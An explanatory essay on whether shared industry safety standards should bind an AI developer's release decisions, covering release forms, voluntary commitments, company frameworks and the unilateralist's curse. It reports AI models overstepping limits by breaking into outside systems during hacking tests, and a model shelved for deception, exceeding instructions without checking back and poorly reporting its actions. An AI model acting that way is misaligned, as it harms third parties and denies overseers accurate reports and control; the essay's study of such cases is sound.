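# Whether shared industry safety standards should constrain a single developer's release decisions

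## What is a release decision, and what have AI developers agreed about it?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and there are others in China and France. A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a trained model available, when, to whom and in what form. The United States, where most of these companies are based, has no general federal law requiring them to get permission before releasing a model.

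Since 2023 the same companies have also signed a series of safety agreements. They have promised to test their models for certain dangers, publish their safety policies and, most recently, let outside auditors check their work. A shared standard is a rule or practice of this kind that several developers agree to follow, whether or not the law requires it. So far each signatory has made its own release decisions. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether it should.

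### The forms of release

Training a model produces a large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further. A release decision is therefore largely a decision about who may have the weights and who may only send requests to a machine that has them.

A developer first uses a new model internally. Staff test it and soon put it to work writing code or running experiments, while the public may not know that it exists. A model with software tools and an internet connection can affect outsiders even at this stage, though many people would not count internal use as a release. In July 2026 a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, turned out to be the work of OpenAI models under test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned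 models* attributes it mainly to a research model that the company had kept for internal use only. The company can easily end internal use by switching the model off, but somebody has to notice the trouble first.

With limited access, the developer lets a chosen group of outsiders use the model, such as professional testers, a government institute, or a few trusted customers. The developer knows who they are, can hold them to a contract, and can end their access. Developers often use this stage to find faults before a wider launch.

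Most people use AI through a third form of release, in which the model runs on the developer's servers. They type into a chat application, or their own software sends requests to the model through an API. The weights never leave the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users excessively. Withdrawal only prevents future use, though. Someone who has already used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. Rivals may also have trained their own systems on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and those systems can keep some of its ability.

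Publishing a model's weights is the one form of release that nobody can undo. Anyone can download the file, run it privately and pass it on. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, fix faults in them, or stop users from training away the safeguards. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has few ways to find out who breaks it. Many researchers and small firms want published weights because of these same features, which let them study the model closely, adapt it, and use it without paying the developer or sending it their data.

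Model weights can become public even when a developer shares them with only a limited group. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online, where anyone could copy them. Theft would have the same result, so the companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in 2023 agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit which employees can access them.

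Each form leaves further choices open. A company can serve the same model with strict safeguards to the public and looser ones to vetted security researchers, or offer it in some countries before others. It can always widen access later, but it can only partly narrow access again, and cannot do so at all once it has published the weights.

### Who decides, and by what rules

A company's leaders make the release decision. Safety staff run tests and report the results, and the chief executive, or a small group around the chief executive, considers them alongside the commercial plans and decides. Under the policy OpenAI published in April 2025, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

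These leaders also have to consider competitors and investors. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had by then postponed its own. Safety staff do not always prevail. The New York Times reported that month, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in and that nobody had acted on them. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

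Most frontier developers have tried to constrain themselves a little in advance by publishing a company framework, which is this account's term for a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before release. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. Later that May, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul that each would write one, and the text they signed is the nearest thing to a common definition. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, describes a framework that works roughly as follows.

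The company first names the severe risks. For each, it sets a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. A threshold might be that the model gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company then tests its models, during development and before release, to see how close they are to the threshold. It also describes the safeguards it would use to keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing the model's behaviour or tightening security around its weights. Finally, it says what it will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

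That last promise is stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments, but the company still chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards suffice. The signatories agreed to take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but none of those actors has a veto. The signatories can also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. Two developers can therefore make opposite release decisions about similar models while both fully follow their own frameworks.

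### The agreements of 2023 and 2024

The first agreement in the series came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that seven companies had accepted voluntary commitments. Eight more joined that September. The signatories included nearly every large American developer at the time, but no Chinese companies and not xAI, which Elon Musk had launched only that July. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

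Among other things, they promised to set up or join a forum to develop shared standards. Within a week, four of them had founded the Frontier Model Forum. The founders were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit organisation funded by its members. It publishes reports on good practice in testing and security, and in March 2025 it announced that its members would share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats. It has no power to stop a member from releasing a model.

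A wider group of developers signed up at the Seoul summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. The sixteen signatories included xAI, the French company Mistral, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other Chinese developers, did not sign, and both later published the weights of very capable models. The signatories agreed to produce their frameworks by the next summit, in France.

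### July to December 2026

The latest round started in July 2026 with an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He called for an American body that would test the most powerful models before their public release, as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 14 July. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body run or funded by an industry that writes rules for its members and may inspect and punish them. According to The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, Hassabis expected AI companies to provide most of the money because the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power.

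A week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its own pre-release models had caused the Hugging Face break-in during a test of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security failure, but later concluded that the models had been misaligned, in the sense that they had resorted to unintended methods to solve hard tasks.

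The news prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations on three separate occasions, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was live, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The models got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm, but two of the three organisations did not know anything had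 happened until Anthropic told them. By 10 September the company had found a fourth case, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

The cases from July suggest that testing before release can itself be risky. All of them happened during tests of dangerous abilities, the kind of testing that developers had been promising since 2023.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development. Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Amodei hoped that the leading companies could agree on common safety standards with help from the American government and other democratic ones. He also committed Anthropic, without waiting for others,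 to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and ABC News reported that Altman promised to do the same. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that Musk instead wanted the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release.

Others rejected it. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the predictions irresponsible and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity had no basis in science. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepted that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. As The Straits Times quotes him, his objection was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

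On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body like the one Hassabis had proposed. Rubio-Licht points out that the July essay had prompted the talks, which began before the previous week's alarm. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

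They had first wanted a federally supervised body, but that plan depended on a White House executive order that never got beyond a draft. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 points to public opposition from Huang and from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Both were summarising The Information's report, and their explanations are broadly compatible. 李 adds that Meta and many developers of models with published weights were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the body's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

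Then, on 29 September, Trump received the heads of the large AI companies and published what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Duball gives the document a second title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It deals mainly with internal controls and independent audits, and Trump described it as "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed agreements in both 2023 and 2024, did not. Zuckerberg and Huang had both resisted a new regulator but accepted this agreement, and it probably helped that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

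In early December the administration's AI task force agreed with the companies on two dates for carrying out the accord, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, found no indication of what would happen to a company that missed a date. The accord's members had not changed, although Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September reports list xAI. In the same week several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed the Dumfries House Principles, a British statement about the values that AI should serve.

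The table shows where twelve developers stand on the main arrangements. The Forum column covers those that had joined by May 2024, and the Seoul column uses the September 2024 list.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul 2024 | White House accord 2026 | Backer of the planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | founder | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | founder | yes | yes | yes |
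| Google | yes | founder | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | founder | yes | no | no |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| xAI | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cohere | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Mistral | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Zhipu | no | no | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no | no |

Suppose a developer from the top of that table has signed everything, run its tests and has a model ready. Its leaders may think the model is safe, while rivals who have seen the results think it should wait. Or the rivals may have already released something similar, while this developer would prefer to hold back. It may also want to publish weights that the others would keep on their servers. A developer's discretion is the range of choices that a shared standard leaves to it in such cases, and the dispute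 is about how wide that range should be.

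## How far do today's standards reach into a release decision?

Suppose a developer is a week from launching a model when its safety team finishes testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Forty volunteers with biology degrees but no experience with dangerous pathogens each wrote a plan for producing a known one. Twenty had only the internet, and the other twenty also had the model. Expert reviewers found two workable plans in the internet-only group and nine in the group with the model. The developer had decided in advance that the model could at most double the number of workable plans, so the limit was four and the model failed.

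The engineers think a filter on questions about pathogens would bring the nine down to three, but they need two weeks to build and test it. The company could launch on Monday anyway, launch late with the filter, give access only to a few vetted customers for now, or abandon the model. The company's obligations depend on the kind of rule it has accepted.

### The failed test under different rules

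A process duty requires a developer to take a step, such as testing or auditing, but does not dictate the release decision. If the rule is that developers must test for biological risk before release, a company that runs the test and gets a bad result has complied and can still launch. Further process duties might require the company to publish the result or wait for its directors to discuss it. Many executives would hesitate to launch after that, but the rules would still allow them to.

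An outcome duty forbids release unless the model meets a stated safety condition. If the condition is the limit of four workable plans, the company cannot launch on Monday, but it can launch two weeks later if the filter works. An outcome duty will therefore often delay or change a model without permanently blocking its release. Much depends on whether the duty defines "release" to include access for vetted customers, and on whether the condition applies to the model with or without its filter. The filter question matters a great deal if the company plans to publish the weights, because anyone running their own copy can leave the filter out.

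Either duty can serve as a floor, which sets the least a developer must do and leaves it free to be stricter. Under a floor, the company's leaders could decide that twenty volunteers are too few to rely on and hold the model back despite its improved score of three. A ceiling also sets the most that anyone can demand of the developer. If the limit of four were a ceiling as well, the company could still choose to wait after the model scored three, but rivals or auditors who wanted a larger trial could only ask for one.

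In all these cases the company could apply the rule to itself. A veto gives that power to someone else, perhaps a government institute, a standards body or a committee of independent directors. The veto holder might refuse permission at a score of three because it distrusts the filter, or grant it at nine because it thinks the test was badly designed. An agreement can limit this discretion by making the veto holder apply a published threshold. Understanding a standard therefore requires knowing both what condition a model has to meet and who decides whether it has met it.

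### The 2023 and Seoul commitments

The commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 mostly require them to follow certain procedures. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits them to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and lists biological risks among the areas to cover. It also lets individual companies make additional commitments, so it sets only a minimum. The developer in the example has done the red-teaming and could launch on Monday under these commitments.

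The developer might not even have had to run the test. Where the 2023 text mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than any model already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release a new model without any duty under those provisions. This was perhaps reasonable when the main worry was unknown abilities in the most powerful models, but a less powerful model could also help someone grow a pathogen.

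The Seoul commitments of 2024 go further. Most of their eight paragraphs describe process duties, from assessing risks to assigning staff and money, but Paragraph IV adds an outcome duty. In AGORA's copy, signatories may continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk after safeguards is below the threshold. Their promise to give up a model altogether applies only when no safeguard can bring the risk below that threshold.

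If the developer in the example had signed the commitments and adopted its limit of four workable plans as its threshold, it could not launch on Monday without breaking its word. But it chose that limit itself. A rival that had chosen to allow five times the internet group's score could launch the same model that day, since nine plans would be under its limit of ten, and both companies would be keeping the same promise. The commitments require each company to explain how it decided on its thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable risk, so outsiders can at least criticise a lax threshold.

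The text also allows companies to define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. Two companies could therefore honestly reach different conclusions about the example model after engineers install the filter. The model would still be over a threshold based on capability alone, but it would be back under one based on remaining risk.

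The company could raise its limit in the week before launch, provided that it published its reasons, because the text has no waiting period. Doing so would look terrible, but the company could argue that it had complied. Signatories must also explain how outsiders are involved in their risk assessments "if at all", which allows a company to involve none. They can withhold details from the public where publication would increase the risk, as a description of a successful pathogen plan would, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

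### Can any layer of the White House accord stop a release?

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*), then sets out four layers of controls and audits.

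The first layer consists of internal controls. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas that include biological threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That clause is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins, and it is the nearest thing in the accord to a duty to achieve an outcome. But it attaches no consequence to releasing a model that might behave otherwise. The accord has no equivalent clause for biological weapons and requires only monitoring in that area.

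Next, each company must empower an internal team to check that the controls work as intended and that "any issues are remediated". The developer in the example would have to address its failed test, but the accord does not define remediation or set a deadline for it. Building the filter before launch would surely count. The company could also argue for launching on Monday and adding the filter two weeks later, which the text, as these outlets report it, does not rule out.

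Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but is not assigned to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. In the example, they operated very well, since the test found the danger a week before launch. An auditor could truthfully report that everything worked while the company prepared to release a model that had failed the test.

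The committee of independent directors has the best chance of stopping a launch, because directors can overrule managers whatever the accord provides, and some already have explicit authority to do so. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and has to make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The accord doesn't ask the other signatories to give their committees the same power. A committee's independence is also limited where one person controls the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta through a majority of shareholder votes.

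None of the four layers forbids the release of an unsafe model or gives anyone outside the company a veto. The accord sets process duties and a general obligation to fix problems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it is light-touch by design. Basu also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as more or less finished. The signatories could add a release rule later, since they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

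The White House's December deadlines do not add one. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording for the directors, whose companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the January date. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in February and receive the first audit report in the summer without missing a deadline.

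A less visible American standard may be more relevant to release. In July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations between the government and the companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, following an executive order that Trump signed in June. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September. The framework could contain anything from a request for early access to a recommended waiting period. It is hard to see why the public should not know whether a failed test has any consequences, even if it may be sensible to keep the details of a biological weapons test secret.

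### The companies' own frameworks

The shared texts leave thresholds to each developer, so the more exact release rules are in the company frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. The three without deployment conditions were those of Cohere, Nvidia and Magic, a small American company that develops AI for programming.

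Cohere signed the Seoul commitments, but METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment in Cohere's framework, which concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, are not among the twelve companies. The rules METR did record can be loosely worded. For example, xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

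OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written rules directly relevant to the failed test. The table shows them as of December 2025. "CBRN" is short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Relevant threshold | Baseline for comparison | What follows if a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "High": meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
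| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | "CBRN-3": significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | None in the definition | Stronger safeguards that bring the risk to an acceptable level |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | "CBRN uplift level 1": help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | External release only after a company governance body accepts the case that the model is safe |

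These are all outcome duties in form, but the example shows how differently they could work. The test fits OpenAI's definition closely because the volunteers had biology degrees and the pathogen was a known one. OpenAI would still need to adjust for its 2021 baseline. The internet group searched today's internet, which is full of AI-generated help that nobody had in 2021. With older tools, the group might have produced one workable plan or none, instead of two. Measured against 2021, the model's contribution would look larger.

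Anthropic's definition covers making, obtaining and using a weapon. A written plan for producing a pathogen is evidence about only one of these stages, and a sceptical executive could say that the later stages remain as hard as ever. A cautious one would reply that the company cannot realistically test those stages and should assume the worst. Anthropic took the cautious course in May 2025, when it applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the threshold.

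Applying Google DeepMind's threshold also requires estimating expected harm from test scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone with this level of skill who attempts an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of success with the internet alone and a 0.45 per cent chance with the model, the same ratio as the two and nine workable plans, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If ten people a year make the attempt, the model adds 10 × 0.0035 × 10,000, or 350 expected deaths a year. If one person makes the attempt every ten years, it adds 3.5. The test doesn't measure how many people will make the attempt, and that number might decide whether the harm counts as severe.

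All three frameworks also rely on the company to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, in phrases such as "sufficiently minimized" and "acceptable levels". Some flexibility is inevitable because nobody can reliably measure how much risk a filter removes, and a rule with an unfounded number might be worse than a vague one.

Companies can also rewrite these rules. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026, and part of its commitment to hold back now depends on what its competitors are doing. A few frameworks have some legal backing. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers.

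OpenAI was still using its High and Critical thresholds in September 2026. That month, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, the higher of the two, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI described the stronger safeguards it would apply for release rather than abandoning the model. Reaching a threshold changes the conditions for a launch, but it prevents the launch only if the company thinks it can't meet them.

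### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI did cancel the release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the launch was off, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for instructions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting its actions.

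OpenAI seems to have applied its own standard. The 2023 commitments require testing but leave the release decision to the company. The Seoul commitments do require a particular outcome, but only for the severe risks and thresholds that a company has chosen. The White House accord, which includes a clause about models accessing systems in unintended ways, did not exist until the next day. Even if it had been in force, OpenAI could have complied by releasing the model with closer monitoring.

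OpenAI's published framework does not obviously explain the decision either. METR's comparison lists three categories of risk in the framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception is not one of them, but it could have mattered indirectly, because a very capable hacking model that misreports its own actions is harder to monitor. *Path to Astra* discusses alignment and monitoring alongside the defences against misuse, so OpenAI may have concluded that its safeguards no longer reduced the cybersecurity risk enough. Jain's reported remarks do not mention such a threshold, though. The more likely explanation is that the company applies an internal alignment standard in addition to its framework.

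If the standard was that a new model should behave no worse than the last one, GPT-6.1 failed by comparison with a relatively well-behaved predecessor. Under the same standard, a company whose previous model was more deceptive could have passed a similar model. A shared threshold would remove that difference, but developers would first have to agree on how to measure deception, and their tests differ.

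Public pressure and the talks with rivals may well have affected how strict a standard OpenAI set for itself. It made the decision about ten weeks after it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two weeks after its chief executive had backed calls for a slower pace. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend that autumn. But no clause that the signatories had agreed to would have stopped OpenAI's leaders from releasing it.

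On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI said it aspired for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, and that it was still working on a framework. *People must remain in control of the future*, which followed on 30 November, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. A documentation rule would be another process duty, but a company that has to write down the evidence during training may discover a problem like GPT-6.1's while it can still change how it trains the model, several months before it announces a launch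 date.

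## Why not let each developer decide for itself?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though nobody outside the company could have forced it to, and a defender of the present system could fairly call that a success. A developer has run the tests and knows its model better than any outsider. It will also take most of the blame if a launch goes wrong.

Supporters of binding standards give three main reasons. A release can endanger people who had no say in it. If several developers could each release something dangerous, the most optimistic one in effect decides for all of them. Competition can also push developers into releases that they would all rather have delayed.

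### Risk to people who did not choose it

The argument about outsiders has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Releasing a frontier model can seriously harm people who are neither the developer nor its customers.
2. Those people have not agreed to the risk and cannot realistically avoid it.
3. The developer collects much of the gain from a release but would pay only part of the cost of a disaster.
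4. Nobody should be the sole judge of a serious risk that they impose on others for their own gain.
5. Therefore someone other than the developer should have a say in the release decision.

Products often injure people who never bought them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which threatened pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Similarly, if a court buys biased AI software to assess defendants, the defendants suffer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests in which Hugging Face had no part, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). However, a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to that break-in.

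People cannot avoid the risk by refusing to use a chatbot, because a stranger could use one to plan an attack on the hospital where they are being treated.

An invented example illustrates the claim about costs. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion would earn an extra $4 billion by launching now instead of in six months, and the early launch has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion. But a court cannot collect more than the company is worth, so the company's expected loss is 1 per cent of $200 billion, or $2 billion. Launching early leaves the company $2 billion better off on average and everyone else $18 billion worse off. Askell and colleagues add that customers cannot easily judge how safe a neural network is. Some harms, such as a decline in trust in what people read online, are also too diffuse to attribute to one company.

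The fourth premise is the most open to objection. People routinely impose risks on strangers without their consent, as every driver does. If everyone at risk had to consent, a single nervous person could ground every aeroplane. Delay also harms people who had no say in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new model would bring such a cure six months sooner, some patients would die because of a six-month delay in its release.

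Drivers, however, take risks under common rules, and can choose their route but not the speed limit. The premise goes no further than that, since it gives outsiders a say but not individual vetoes. The point about patients is harder to answer. Whoever makes the rule must weigh the harm from waiting as well as the harm from an accident. But that is a poor reason to leave the decision to a company that earns $4 billion if it decides one way.

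A more awkward objection is that a developer's rivals are not the people at risk. Google and Anthropic have no better claim than OpenAI to speak for the hospital's patients, and both would gain from an OpenAI delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The companies have partly conceded the point. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* recommends that decisions about the pace of AI go through democratic processes rather than rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by July the heads of three leading companies all wanted some outside check. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Hassabis wanted his industry-funded standards body, and Altman wanted an American-led international forum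 that would certify companies and countries.

Concern for outsiders best supports Amodei's agency, because a government is accountable, though imperfectly, to the people at risk. That concern supports an industry standard only as a stopgap, and only if the standard makes developers more careful than they would otherwise be.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers would release too much even if they did not care about profit and released a model only when they believed the world would be better for it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each take the same step alone, and each slightly misjudges its value, the one who acts will tend to be the one who overestimated it most. This is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest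 bidder has often paid too much.

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a case from Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, hardly any rabbits lived in the wild there, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm and some good hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, regardless of how many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

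In the paper's mathematical model, a release has a true value V, which is positive if it would do more good than harm. Each developer has only an estimate, equal to V plus its own random error, and releases if that estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1, so the release would be harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A developer will then wrongly release only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

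If five developers judge independently and each has an 84 per cent chance of correctly holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42 per cent. At least one therefore releases 58 per cent of the time. That figure is about 50 per cent with four developers and 87 per cent with twelve. A majority vote among the five would wrongly allow release only 3 per cent of the time, because at least three would have to be wrong together.

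Requiring every developer to get the consent of all the others produces the same error in reverse. If a model is worth +1 and release requires all five to agree, one developer with an error below −1 is enough to stop it, and by the same arithmetic this happens 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Norse god Baldr. The underworld would release him only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

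| Who can decide to release | Chance that a harmful model (−1) gets out | Chance that a good model (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 58% |

The majority rule looks best here partly because the table treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If harmful and good models come up equally often, requiring unanimity beats a majority vote only when releasing a harmful model is more than about 18 times as bad as delaying a good one. The difference is probably smaller than that for a chat service the developer can switch off, but it could easily be that large for the published weights of a model that could help start a pandemic.

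Developers could also correct for the curse without any agreement, as sensible bidders do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. Each developer would ask what it should believe about the model if it were the only one in favour of release. Under the assumptions in Bostrom and colleagues, each of four developers should release only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. The harmful model is then released 9 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the good one is still released 94 per cent of the time. But the developer that most needs this correction is the least inclined to make it. If three developers raise their threshold and the fourth does not, the fourth will usually decide whether the model is released.

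Bostrom and his co-authors therefore propose a common rule, the "principle of conformity". Under it, people who could each act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. They can share evidence, adjust their beliefs, or follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" and defer to a group decision that they think is wrong.

Critics reply that conformity has a bad record. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who did good by acting against the consensus, among them Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands. It also quotes the 2016 paper's concession that universal conformity might not have had a net positive effect historically. The paper's explanation is that societies have usually suppressed mavericks too much, so a bias towards acting alone brought them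 closer to a sensible balance. AI developers are hardly suppressed in this way, since investors and customers reward them for launching.

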